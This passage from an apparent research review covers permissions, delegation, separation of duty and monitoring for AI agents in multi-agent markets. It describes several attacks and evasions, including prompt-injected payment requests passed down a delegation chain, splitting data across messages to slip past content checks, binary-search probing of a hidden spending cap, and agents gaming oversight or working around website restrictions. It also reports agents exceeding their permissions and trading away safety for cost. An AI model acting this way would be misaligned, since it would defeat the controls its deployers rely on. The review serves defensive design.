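Planning first helped three of the four models, probably because the agent could compare an unexpected instruction with its plan. The models were more likely to ask for confirmation before an action that looked irreversible, such as deleting data. Subtler sabotage, such as marking unfinished tasks as done, tended to succeed more often.

These figures show that a company can't rely on these models to protect their own permissions. The researchers tested no defences, so the figures don't measure how often attacks would succeed against agents with well-enforced roles.

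Newer models vary widely in how often they attempt an unauthorised action when an attacker presents it as necessary for the user's task. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models, some from 2026, in which the 15 flagship models attempted such an action in 18.9% of cases on average, and the 12 cheaper models in 60.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted it, and GPT-4o mini always did. The attacker's wording also mattered. GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28.3% of cases when the attacker asked for it crudely, and in every case when the action appeared to be part of the task.

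These results aren't comparable with GrantBox's, because the attacks differed. But cheap models were easier to mislead than expensive ones in this test, which is a concern for agent markets because Tomašev and colleagues expect businesses to give most work to cheap, specialised agents.

Agents also use more privilege than they need even when nobody is attacking them. In a test by Yang and colleagues, the worst model, Qwen3-8B, used a broad tool unnecessarily in 64.9% of tasks. Most models were most likely to use unneeded administrator rights or skip a validation or approval step, and least likely to choose tools that affected more people or systems than the task required.

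Yang and colleagues then added an instruction to prefer the least privileged tool, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level before moving up. The instruction reduced unnecessary use of broad tools, but less so after the narrow tools had returned temporary errors. That is a serious weakness, because such errors often prompt agents to switch to broad tools.

Training worked better. After being rewarded for keeping to narrow tools on similar tasks, Qwen3-8B used a broad tool unnecessarily in 27.0% of tasks and lost little general ability. Ordinary safety training, which taught Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, cut its score for carrying them out from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of broad tools on legitimate requests rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

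All the mitigation tests used small models in simulations, so the effects may not be the same size in the best current agents. Agents have also made poor choices outside simulations. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites.

A role stops an agent from using a broad tool unnecessarily only if the role excludes that tool. The agent may then fail at its task when a narrower tool is temporarily unavailable, but that is usually the safer outcome.

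### Two harmless roles that add up to a leak

Suppose a company has two more agents, *a*₃ and *a*₄, that share a folder of notes.

| Agent | May read | May write or send |
|---|---|---|
| *a*₃, customer support | customer records | shared notes |
| *a*₄, partner relations | shared notes | email to outside addresses |

Agent *a*₃ can't send anything outside the company, and *a*₄ can't open customer records. After a late delivery, *a*₃ writes a note for its colleagues that includes the customer's name and address. Agent *a*₄ later searches the notes for examples of late deliveries and emails this one to the courier company. The enforcement point correctly allowed four requests, but a customer's personal details still left the company. No attacker was involved, though one who could influence either agent might obtain many more records the same way.

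Companies often have a rule against this combination, but apply it to one agent at a time. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a fictional company whose policy forbids any agent to both read the database and send email outside the company. If a task seems to need both, the system removes the permission to send. The rule guards against what Willison called the "lethal trifecta" of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out. Parkinson and colleagues would forbid much the same combination in a single session. The rule would also restrain a deceptive agent, but *a*₃ and *a*₄ each comply with it.

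The data labels used in information-flow control can close this gap if they also pass from agent to agent. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes how this works through shared files. Writing *ℓ* for a label and ⊔ for the operation that combines two labels and keeps the restrictions of both, the system makes two updates:

- when *a*₃ writes to the notes, *ℓ*(notes) becomes *ℓ*(notes) ⊔ *ℓ*(*a*₃);
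- when *a*₄ reads them, *ℓ*(*a*₄) becomes *ℓ*(*a*₄) ⊔ *ℓ*(notes).

Agent *a*₃ has read customer records, so its label is "sensitive". The label passes to the notes and then to *a*₄, so the system blocks *a*₄ when it tries to send mail. It would allow the message only after an authorised step had removed the sensitive details. The paper's proof assumes that the system controls every route between the agents. Strict labels can also block harmless mail, so in this example it would be simpler to keep two folders and let *a*₄ read only the one without customer data.

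Some systems inspect the content of messages instead of tracking labels, and agents can evade this inspection by splitting information across messages. If one agent sends "12" and another sends "34", neither message contains the access code 1234, but a third agent can assemble it. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 480 cases where an agent proposed a forbidden use of a record it had received in fragments. Checking each fragment separately let 413 of these uses through, while checking the fragments together let none through. Both methods allowed 459 of 480 permitted uses, so the combined check did not stop the forbidden uses by blocking everything.

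The researchers deliberately split the records, so the result of 413 out of 480 does not measure how common such leaks are. When models wrote their own messages from the fragments, an agent reassembled a forbidden record in only 3 of 60 cases, all with the same model.

The combined check also has to work out which fragments belong together. When the fragments were spread across as many agents as possible, it failed to do this in 19 of 168 cases, although all the information was available. The system let those proposals continue. Refusing whatever it failed to identify would also have blocked some permitted uses.

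### Delegation that can only narrow authority

Agents in a market also ask each other to do things, which creates a new kind of confused deputy. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but doesn't mention that the user allowed only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The bank can identify the finance agent but can't tell that the request began with a stranger's email.

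According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, language models are especially prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction. In a variant, the agent that lacks a permission creates a new agent that has it.

The standard remedy is to let authority shrink but never grow as agents pass it on. If *G*₀ is what the user has authorised and *T*ᵢ is what the *i*-th agent needs for its part of the task, that agent receives

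*G*ᵢ = *G*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *T*ᵢ, so *G*ᵢ ⊆ *G*ᵢ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ *G*₀.

In the invoice case, *G*₀ contains only permission to read the inbox, so the finance agent can't receive permission to pay, whatever the email contains. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that put these limits in cryptographically signed tokens, whose permissions a holder can narrow but not widen. The signature doesn't ensure that the initial limits were sensible, and some of these systems choose those limits by matching permissions to the meaning of the task.

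*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) adds that every step in the chain should be cryptographically traceable to a human's grant of authority. *DelegateGuard* (2026) raises the questions of whether an agent may pass on its authority at all, and whether that authority ends when the user withdraws it. If someone shuts down a supervising agent but its sub-agents keep running, they may be left unsupervised. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls these "orphaned instances" and recommends that a change of permissions interrupt agents mid-task.

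Narrowing a token does not limit what the receiving agent can do under its own role. The finance agent, for example, may have standing permission to make payments. If it treats the first agent's message as an ordinary instruction and pays under its own role, it never uses the narrowed token. The payment service should therefore require both the finance agent's role and a grant from the user whose money it is.

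This rule can't apply to everything in an agent market. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to hire one another because they have different skills and tools. An agent that buys a market report has no access to the seller's database, so the intersection of their permissions would be empty and the seller could never answer. It seems more workable for the buyer's grant to limit what the seller may do with the buyer's resources, and for the seller's own rules to govern the seller's data. But the seller then has to decide whether each buyer is entitled to the answer, which is the same problem as with the salaries.

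### Limits that several agents share

Narrowing a grant also does not preserve limits on quantity. In Zhou and Zhang's example, two purchasing agents each have a grant no broader than the original, yet together they can exceed it. A token records what its holder may do but not what other agents have already done, so the system needs a shared record of the limit.

Let *L* be the limit, *B* the amount already bought and *H* the amount on hold for orders in progress. Before an agent orders a quantity *q*, the system checks that

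*B* + *H* + *q* ≤ *L*

and adds *q* to *H* in the same indivisible step. The table follows the two purchasing agents, A and B, when the first order runs into trouble.

| Event | Bought | On hold | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user authorises one purchase | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent A reserves the item and sends the order | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent B asks to buy the item and the system refuses | 0 | 1 | 0 |
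| The shop does not reply to agent A in time | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The user cancels the authorisation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The shop confirms that the order went through | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The item stays on hold after the timeout because the order may have gone through. When the user cancels, the system can block a second attempt but can't undo the first without the shop's help. Zhou and Zhang also propose that the record include the version of the user's authorisation each order relied on, so that the system can check whether that authorisation was still valid.

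A single company can keep this record in one database. In a market, agents with different owners would have to report to a shared database, which would not include purchases made outside the market. The simplest protection is often to limit the available money, for instance with a payment card that has a fixed balance.

### Looking for dangerous combinations in advance

Engineers can also search for harmful combinations before any agent starts work. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that a review should cover both an agent's own permissions and what it could reach through other agents it can influence. Parisel's method is a static analysis, meaning it examines the permissions without running the agents. PRISM's blast radius, by contrast, follows connections between one agent's tools.

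It first measures how far apart two resources are in the organisation. If the smallest unit that contains both is at depth *D*, with the whole organisation at depth 0, their distance is

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *F* runs from 1 to 2 and is higher for sensitive resources. In Parisel's invented company, finance and engineering both belong to the operations division at depth 1. With *F* = 1.75, a finance resource and an engineering resource are 1.75 × 1/8 ≈ 0.219 apart. Two resources in the same finance team are only about 0.014 apart.

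The method then draws an arrow from agent *U* to agent *V* if *U* could have a significant influence on *V*. *U* must be able to reach *V*, either by writing to something *V* can read or by exchanging messages with it. If they share a resource, the method finds the largest distance between anything *U* can write and anything *V* can read. If they can exchange messages, it compares all their permissions. It draws the arrow if the result reaches a threshold *θ* that the organisation chooses.

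An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own permissions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. The organisation limits how far apart the resources in this set may be. It also approves each arrow individually. Finally, the method flags three patterns as possible collusion:

- One agent can approve access for a second agent and can also influence it.
- One agent can approve access for a second agent, which can influence the approver.
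- One agent can influence another, and their combined reach covers two areas that the organisation wants to keep apart.

Parisel illustrates the second pattern with an agent that requests a release and writes the evidence a second agent reads before deciding. Each agent has an effective distance of about 0.219, well under the example's limit of 0.5, so reviewing them separately would find nothing wrong. The analysis flags them as a pair because the first agent can influence the second's decision.

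However, the method can miss the leak between *a*₃ and *a*₄. *a*₃ can write only to the shared notes, which are also the only thing *a*₄ can read. The distance from the notes to themselves is zero, so no arrow appears unless the threshold is also zero. The formula compares what the first agent writes with what the second reads, but the danger comes from what the first reads and where the second sends it. The analysis could catch the pair if the two agents could also exchange messages, because it would then compare all their permissions.

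Parisel acknowledges several other limits. The analysis ignores the order of events and assigns no distance between reading a file and deleting it. It treats every possible influence as real, so a flagged pair needs review but is not proof that anything is wrong. The method has been demonstrated only on the invented company, so its rate of false alarms is unknown.

The organisation must also repeat the analysis whenever permissions change. For *n* agents with up to *m* permissions each, this can require *n*(*n* − 1)*m*² comparisons, or about 2.5 billion for 1,000 agents with 50 permissions each. A computer can manage that for a periodic review, but perhaps not each time an agent joins a busy market.

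Agents can cause some harms together without having any dangerous permissions. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating. Two agents registered as sellers could do the same while staying within their roles. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious patterns in transactions and making agents forfeit a deposit for proven misconduct.

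### Barriers between sub-markets

Tomašev and colleagues would also divide the market into sub-markets separated by firewalls. An agent in the code-execution sub-market could not directly call one in the data-access sub-market. Its request would have to pass through a monitored gateway that deliberately makes crossing slow or difficult. They propose this mainly to prevent sudden, uncontrolled growth in the agents' collective abilities, but it could also limit ordinary misuse. In one of the Five Eyes scenarios, poor separation lets an attacker who has compromised a customer-support agent move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

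A firewall that blocked only direct calls would not stop *a*₃ and *a*₄, because neither calls the other. The firewall would have to cover shared folders, databases and search indices as well as messages. It would also have to deal with agents that hold roles on both sides, and with owners who run an agent in each sub-market and pass data between them privately. Parisel notes that blocking direct links is not enough, because influence can travel through intermediate agents.

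If the gateway checks each request separately, it has the same weakness as the fragment-by-fragment check that let through 413 of 480 forbidden uses. It would need to keep a record of what has already passed through it and where the data came from.

Useful work in a market often requires agents to cross these barriers. In Tomašev and colleagues' example of financial analysis, one agent extracts figures from company filings and another runs code on them. If every such job has to go through a slow gateway, operators will be tempted to create standing exceptions, which may end up covering most of the traffic. Barriers therefore seem most useful around a few especially dangerous abilities that ordinary jobs rarely need. Nobody has tested the proposed design, so its benefits and drawbacks are still guesses.

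### Separation of duty between copies of one model

Separation of duty prevents any single party from both proposing and approving a sensitive action. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance applies this to agents by giving them distinct roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". It recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes.

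Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that separates planning an action from approving, executing and auditing it. A fixed program, not a model, grants each approval, which covers one exact action and can be used only once. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, though much of the improvement came from a sandbox. The system also wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Jing did not test colluding agents, but cites a warning that separation of duty fails if agents can approve each other's requests, since this amounts to approving their own.

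Two agents can have different names, keys and roles while running the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often such agents fail together. In 18,000 tasks, one agent handed work to another, and fixed rules determined whether each had met its requirements. When both agents ran Mistral Small, both failed in 90.0% of the tasks in which at least one did. The odds of one failing were about 780 times as high if the other had failed.

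Suppose an approval involves two agents that each make a mistake in 10% of cases. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in 1% of cases, and the second agent would catch nine in ten of the first one's errors. If their mistakes overlapped as much as in the experiment, both would be wrong in about 9.5% of cases, and the second agent would catch only about one in twenty.

This calculation probably overstates the problem for a real approver. The second agent in the experiment was continuing the work, and a model may do better when its only job is to look for mistakes. The 90% figure also comes from one fairly small model. Still, an approval by a copy is worth less than one by an independent reviewer.

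Bhardwaj and colleagues found that using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the overlap. Choosing a model from another company did not significantly reduce it further. A market could therefore require the agent proposing an action and the agent approving it to run different models, and check this against the models recorded at registration. The registry would need to record the underlying model accurately, because two products with different names may use the same one.

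If both agents are copies and read the same email, an injected instruction that misleads the first is also likely to mislead the second. The approver should preferably see the proposed action and trusted records, such as the original order and the supplier's verified account, without the email. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar separation in multi-CaMeL, a system that sends trusted instructions through one channel and data from tools through another.

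Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in coordinating copies of one model, since copies may be less likely to have conflicting aims. That similarity is a drawback when one copy has to approve another's actions, because an approver is useful only if it sometimes disagrees. For an action such as a large payment, a fixed rule or a person provides a more independent check than a second copy.

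## How do role permissions combine with an organisation's rules and with contracts?

An agent in a market must follow the limits of its registered role, the rules of the company that deploys it, and any contract for the job. Tomašev and colleagues don't explain how these three would combine.

| | Registered role | Organisation's policy | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | the market's operator | the company that deploys the agent | the buyer and the seller |
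| What it can express | which tools and data the agent may use | spending caps, required approvals, working hours | price, quantity, quality, deadlines, duties |
| When it acts | at each request in the market | before a request leaves the company | at signing, during the job and after delivery |
| Who answers for a breach | the agent's owner, to the market | the manager responsible, to the company | the party that broke it, to the other party |

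Outsiders usually can't see a company's internal policy. A supplier that receives an order above the company's spending cap may still be able to hold the company to the order, so the company has to enforce the cap before the order goes out.

### All three must permit the action

The simplest way to combine the limits is to take their intersection:

allowed actions = role ∩ organisation's policy ∩ contract.

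Suppose a purchasing company deploys an agent whose market role allows it to place orders but not make payments. The company caps each order at 5,000 euros. A café hires the company to buy paper cups. Their contract names one supplier, Alder, and limits total spending to 2,000 euros. The agent makes four requests in turn.

| Request | Role | Company policy | Contract | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
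| Order cups from Alder for 1,800 | permits | permits | permits | allow |
| Order lids from Alder for 300 | permits | permits | forbids: the total would be 2,100 | refuse |
| Order lids from another supplier for 150 | permits | permits | forbids: wrong supplier | refuse |
| Pay Alder's invoice for 1,800 | forbids | no rule | requires the company to pay | refuse |

The company's cap makes no difference here because the contract's limit is lower. The cap would matter if the agent accepted another job worth 8,000 euros.

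The designer also has to decide what happens when the role, the policy or the contract has no rule about an action. It seems more workable to require explicit permission only from the role, and let the policy and the contract only take permissions away, than to require it from all three. Refusing everything that isn't explicitly permitted is normally the safe choice, but if that applied to the contract, the agent couldn't read Alder's catalogue, because the café's contract doesn't mention catalogues.

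Combining rules the wrong way can remove a limit. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment protocol in which the owner writes spending policies for an agent. Each policy can check the amount, the time of day, the recipient, the blockchain, the type of transaction, whether the agent has paid under that policy before, the remaining balance and the budget. A payment goes through if any one policy permits it, and otherwise a person reviews it. This makes it easy to add permissions, such as the right to pay a second supplier. But if someone entered the company's cap and the café's contract as two separate policies, the agent could spend up to 5,000 euros with any supplier, because the company's policy alone would permit it.

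Wang makes the owner responsible for avoiding overly broad policies and requires a fingerprint or face scan before a budget increase takes effect. The software is public, but Wang leaves the results of the planned security and speed tests to a later report.

### Adding agents to a company's existing rules

Most companies already have rules about which employees can open which files. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, show how to extend such rules to agents without rewriting them. An agent can open a folder only if it is acting for a person who can open it, through an unbroken chain of delegation, and has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the folder belongs. If *H* is the set of people who can open the folder, *D* the agents acting for them and *S* the agents with a suitable session, the new rule is

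access = *H* ∪ (*D* ∩ *S*).

For example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent starts a session in the engineering department. It can then open the engineering folders that Bob can open. After an hour, the agent drops out of *D* and loses access, while Bob's access stays the same. Ibrahim and Li prove that their method never changes what any person can open, and that every agent's access traces back to a person who has the same access. One assumption of the proof is that the system always distinguishes agents from people.

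The speed tests used invented data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest test, with about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 5.3. The average more than doubled because a few checks were slow.

In Ibrahim and Li's rules, however, a delegation is not limited to one kind of access. If Bob can both read and edit a folder, the agent acting for him can do both, unless the designer adds a condition. A registered role could supply that condition. An agent registered as a document reader would be unable to edit the folder, even though Bob can.

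Mouzouni (2026), in *Context Kubernetes*, applies the limit earlier, when a company registers an agent. The system rejects the agent's profile unless its permissions are a strict subset of its user's:

*P*(agent) ⊂ *P*(user).

The user must therefore be able to do at least one thing the agent can't. This is a weak limit, because a user with 100 permissions could give an agent 99 of them. The system also rejects a profile that would let the agent act with less approval than the user needs.

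The approval levels probably do more to restrain the agent. The company decides which actions the agent can take freely, which the user must confirm, which need strong approval and which the agent can never request. In Mouzouni's example of a sales department, an agent can read records freely but needs confirmation to change most of them. It needs strong approval to email anyone outside the company, and it can never commit to a price. Strong approval has to come through a channel the agent can't read or write to, and the person approving has to authenticate separately. Mouzouni examined the published designs of four large platforms, from Microsoft, Salesforce, Amazon and Google, and found that none enforced all of these conditions.

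In a test of five attacks, ordinary role-based access control (RBAC) stopped four and Context Kubernetes stopped all five. The attack that RBAC missed was an email containing confidential prices. Context Kubernetes stopped it by holding every outside email for approval, not by detecting the prices, so RBAC with the same approval rule would probably have stopped it too. In another test, with 200 queries, a simple filter on document permissions leaked nothing between departments, while Context Kubernetes leaked 307 items. Mouzouni attributes the leaks to a feature that lets departments share information. Both tests used an invented firm of ten people, so they are weak evidence about real companies.

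### Conflicts that an intersection cannot settle

An intersection can leave the agent with no way to finish its work. Suppose Alder introduces a minimum order of 2,500 euros, but the café's contract forbids orders that large. The enforcement point works correctly, but the agent can't buy the cups, and it may waste time retrying or look for a way around the limits.

Before accepting a job, the company could check that at least one complete plan fits within all the limits. AESP does part of this by comparing a contract's price with the owner's policies before the agent signs. But Alder could change its minimum after the agent signs, so the agent also needs a person who can renegotiate the contract or cancel the job.

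Duties can conflict as well. The café's contract might require the company to delete the café's delivery address after 30 days, while the company's own policy requires it to keep complete order records for seven years. The company could program the agent to put company policy first and block the deletion, but the company would still be liable to the café for breaking the contract. It would do better to look for such conflicts before signing.

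Some terms don't translate into a set of permitted actions. If the café asks for "sturdy cups at a reasonable price", the enforcement point can check the price per cup against a maximum, but a person or another program has to judge whether the cups are sturdy.

### Permissions and obligations

An obligation, unlike a permission, requires someone to act. The café's contract obliges the company to pay Alder, and the agent's role forbids the agent from paying. The two don't contradict each other if the company's finance department makes the payment. But if everyone assumes the agent will pay, Alder doesn't get paid, and no enforcement point detects a forbidden request.

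Security researchers recognised this limit of RBAC long before AI agents existed. In *Organization based access control*, Kalam, Baida and colleagues argued that existing models couldn't fully express policies that include prohibitions, obligations and recommendations. In their model, OrBAC, first presented in 2003, every rule belongs to an organisation and refers to a role, an activity, a group of objects and a context. The purchasing company could write that a purchaser (role) must file (activity) receipts (objects) for orders above 1,000 euros (context). Another company could set different rules for the same agent.

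Later versions deal with several organisations. *Multi-OrBAC*, by Abou El Kalam and Deswarte, expresses the policies of cooperating organisations in a common framework while leaving each free to choose its own platform and services. In *PolyOrBAC*, the provider and the user of each web service sign a contract that covers the service's functions, each side's liability and the security rules. A program checks their interactions against the contract as they happen. This is a close precedent for combining an organisation's rules with contracts in an agent market.

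Detecting a broken obligation is easier than preventing one. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* identifies which policies a system can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. A monitor that can only stop the program can enforce "never pay a supplier" by stopping it just before a payment, but it can't enforce "file the receipt eventually", because the agent might always file it later. Adding a deadline lets the monitor detect that the agent has failed to file, but stopping the agent then doesn't get the receipt filed.

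The company can press the agent to perform a duty by making a later permission depend on it, for example by refusing a second order until the agent has filed the receipt for the first. This doesn't work for the last duty in a job unless the agent or its owner is still waiting for something, such as payment. The company therefore needs to record who must do what by when, what counts as proof, and who takes over if the duty isn't performed.

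### What happens when no agent has the duty

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied teams whose agents could fix safety problems but often didn't. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. Both had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it could not do both.

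The teams sacrificed more safety to save money than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 35–36 points for two other models and about 5 points or less for the remaining two.

The coders all had tools for editing files in a shared workspace, so a lack of permission doesn't explain the gap. The manager had given each coder one part of the program, and coders tended to keep to that part even when they noticed the whole program was causing harm. The researchers checked whether any agent in a run had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average difference between single agents and teams.

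Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program's safety and authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. When the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, the gain was 32 points. Telling every coder to take responsibility for safety did not reliably help.

The results were less clear in a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation. The lead and the document together again worked most reliably, but the lead alone gave inconsistent results. All the agents were Claude models working towards a shared goal, so the experiment can't show whether a safety lead would help among agents with competing owners.

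Narrow roles could make the problem worse in a market, because a coder registered for one part of a program might have neither the duty nor the permission to fix another part. The registry could therefore make one agent responsible for the safety of each joint product and give it the permissions it needs. Letting that agent change everything would conflict with least privilege. A reviewer that can only reject unsafe work would need fewer permissions, but when Srinivasan and colleagues had reviewers check each coder's work for safety, the teams did not reliably improve.

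### Smart contracts and deposits

A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out agreed terms automatically. Tomašev and colleagues would use smart contracts to hold a task's payment terms and limits, such as how much computing the agent may use and which data it must not access. If the finished work fails the contract's checks, the program withholds payment and alerts the market's overseers.

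AESP has a standard form for such agreements. The buyer's and seller's agents sign the same record of the parties, item, price, currency, delivery deadline and arbitrator. The record also states whether the deal requires escrow, where a third party holds the money until delivery. Neither side can change the terms afterwards without invalidating the signatures. AESP doesn't hold the money, so the parties need a separate escrow service.

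A program can easily compare a price with a limit or a date with a deadline. But an AESP agreement describes the item only in a line of text, and a program can't use the words "sturdy paper cups" to check whether the cups leak. The parties can agree on a measurable test, such as whether a cup holds hot water for 30 minutes. This prevents some disputes, but Alder could still deliver cups that pass the test and collapse when someone picks them up.

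Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an AI judge could assess complicated work and return a pass or fail for the smart contract to act on. They want independent bodies to provide the judges and test them strictly, because a party could try to manipulate a judge. Alder, for instance, might hide an instruction to approve the delivery in its quality report. A person should probably hear appeals when the sum is large or the terms are vague.

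They would also require an agent to pay a deposit before it accepts a task with serious consequences. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to the harmed party or an insurance pool.

The size of the deposit depends on how accurate the overseer is. Let *G* be what an agent gains by cheating, which it keeps even if caught, and *B* the deposit. The overseer takes the deposit from a cheat with probability *q* and from an honest agent, by mistake, with probability *e*. Leaving aside any loss of future business, honesty pays better if −*eB* > *G* − *qB*, which means

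*B* > *G* / (*q* − *e*), provided *q* > *e*.

Suppose cheating gains 400 euros and the overseer wrongly punishes 2% of honest agents.

| Share of cheats punished | Deposit needed | Honest agent's expected loss per job |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | more than 513 euros | about 10 euros |
| 50% | more than 833 euros | about 17 euros |

An honest agent that earns less than this expected loss on a job has no reason to take it. If the overseer can't tell cheating from honest work, *q* equals *e* and no deposit is large enough. Vague contract terms make this confusion more likely, so deposits work best for breaches that are easy to prove, such as taking the money and delivering nothing.

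### Who controls the registry

Someone has to define the market's roles, approve registrations, appoint judges and hear appeals. Tomašev and colleagues accept that this requires some central infrastructure, and they warn that powerful people or a group of AI agents could take control of it. Whoever controlled the registry could give allies broader roles or quietly add permissions to an existing role.

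Requiring the role, the company's policy and the contract all to allow an action gives partial protection. If a captured registry gave the purchasing agent permission to make payments, the company could still forbid them. But a dishonest owner writes its own company policy and can arrange a contract with an accomplice, so the role may be the only effective restriction on that owner's agent. The requirement also lets the registry shut a competitor out of the market by refusing to register its agents, and neither the competitor's policy nor its contracts could override that refusal.

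*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a separation of powers in which one branch would set the rules for a task, another would carry it out, and a third would verify the result before anyone could use it. Disputes would go to a "Judicial DAO". A DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) is a group that makes collective decisions through rules written in software, usually by having members vote with digital tokens. Ruan claims that placing overseers in separate institutions from the agents they oversee would prevent capture.

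Separate branches offer little protection if the same people control all of them. *Economic DAO Governance* (2024) notes that in many DAOs, a small group of active token holders, often connected to the founders, appears to hold control in practice. Most other holders don't vote because it isn't worth their time. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and the proposed system would run on NetX's blockchain and token, so anyone assessing it would need to know who holds the tokens. The working paper illustrates the design with a hypothetical international settlement and acknowledges that it has not yet established when participants would accept a DAO's decisions as legitimate.

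*Economic DAO Governance* proposes auctioning control of a DAO, so even a majority holder would have to outbid everyone else to keep control. This might remove complacent founders from an ordinary business, but it seems a poor way to choose who runs a role registry, because the highest bidder could be the company with the most to gain from lax rules or from excluding its competitors.

A market could separate these powers without tokens. An industry standards body could define the roles, a registrar could approve applications, and independent arbitrators could hear appeals, with each funded separately. If the registrar also had to publish every change to a role's permissions, companies could notice when a role became broader and tighten their own policies.

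## How much should agents be told about the rules and monitoring they work under?

The operator of an agent market can withhold three kinds of information from an agent: business data outside its role, the limits of its own permissions, and the design of the monitoring and oversight. Tomašev and colleagues want to withhold the design of the oversight, because agents that understand it could game it. That argument doesn't apply to an agent's own permissions, which it usually needs to know to do its work. How much the operator should disclose about monitoring depends on how much of the agents' activity it can check, and on whether penalties deter AI agents at all.

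### Business data and the agent's own permissions

Business data is the simplest case. The data analyst *a*₁ doesn't need salaries to write a sales report, and it can't leak salaries it never reads. But an agent sometimes needs a fact from outside its task to follow the rules. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that mishandles a document because it can't see who the recipient is or what the document is for. The company's identity system or the document's metadata often contains the missing fact. In the paper's tests, models sometimes avoided such violations, sometimes committed them and sometimes failed on harmless versions of the same task. A label such as "internal only" would give the agent what it needs without revealing much else. The enforcement point could also do the recipient lookup itself.

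An agent that knows its own limits can plan within them. In Microsoft's system, Malik and colleagues give the agent the most specific reason for each refusal without revealing the rest of the permission structure. Refusals fell over the eight months, which they attribute to agents learning their boundaries. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that an agent has a chance to correct itself when a call fails visibly, but gets no warning when a call breaks a policy and succeeds, and the record may look like a success.

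Explaining a refusal matters most when the refusal was mistaken. If an agent is told which rule blocked its action, it can report that rule for an engineer to fix. Otherwise, it can report only that the task failed.

A malicious agent can also learn from refusals, even unexplained ones. Suppose a company sets a spending cap below 10,000 euros and doesn't tell the agent the amount. An agent that can cancel the orders that go through could find the cap to the nearest euro in 14 trial orders by halving the range each time. Hiding the cap achieves little unless the company also notices the repeated attempts and stops them.

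### Hidden tools and forbidden tools

Malik and colleagues show the model only the tools its agent may use. The alternative is to show the model every tool and tell it which ones are forbidden. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared the two methods on 200 tasks designed to tempt a model into using a forbidden tool. In one, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

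| Model | All tools visible, no rule | All tools visible, allowed tools listed | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list. The other figures probably overstate the problem, because the test forced the models to pick a tool every time. The models are also small or fairly old. A working enforcement point would block a forbidden choice anyway, so hiding tools mainly affects how useful the agent is.

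Uppala's second test measured usefulness and let the models choose not to call a tool. Compared with listing the allowed tools, hiding the forbidden ones raised Llama's success rate on 140 permitted requests from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. Haiku's stayed at about 19%. Another 100 requests were impossible with the agent's own tools. On these, hiding the forbidden tools raised the rate at which Qwen correctly called no tool from 35% to 86%. Llama's rate rose only from 13% to 29%, so it still called a permitted but unsuitable tool most of the time.

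Hiding tools has another drawback in a market where agents hire one another. An agent that can't see a refund tool may tell a customer that refunds are impossible, when another agent could make one. The operator could hide the tool but tell the agent that the payments agent handles refunds. That note would be much shorter than a full list of allowed tools, which Uppala estimates at about 25,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads) per request for a registry of 500 tools.

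### Showing agents how powerful their tools are

An agent may also have to choose between a narrow tool and a broad one when its role permits both. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* reports an experiment from October 2026 on whether privilege labels improve this choice. The experiment reused Yang and colleagues' 544 scenarios, each of which offers three narrow tools and three broad ones. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The narrow tools make the change through the normal personnel system, while one of the broad tools writes directly to the employee database and skips the checks. The first call to each narrow tool returned a temporary error and the second always succeeded, so an agent never needed a broad tool.

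Eight models ran every scenario under five conditions:

- no extra information;
- an instruction to use the least privilege and to retry at the same level after an error;
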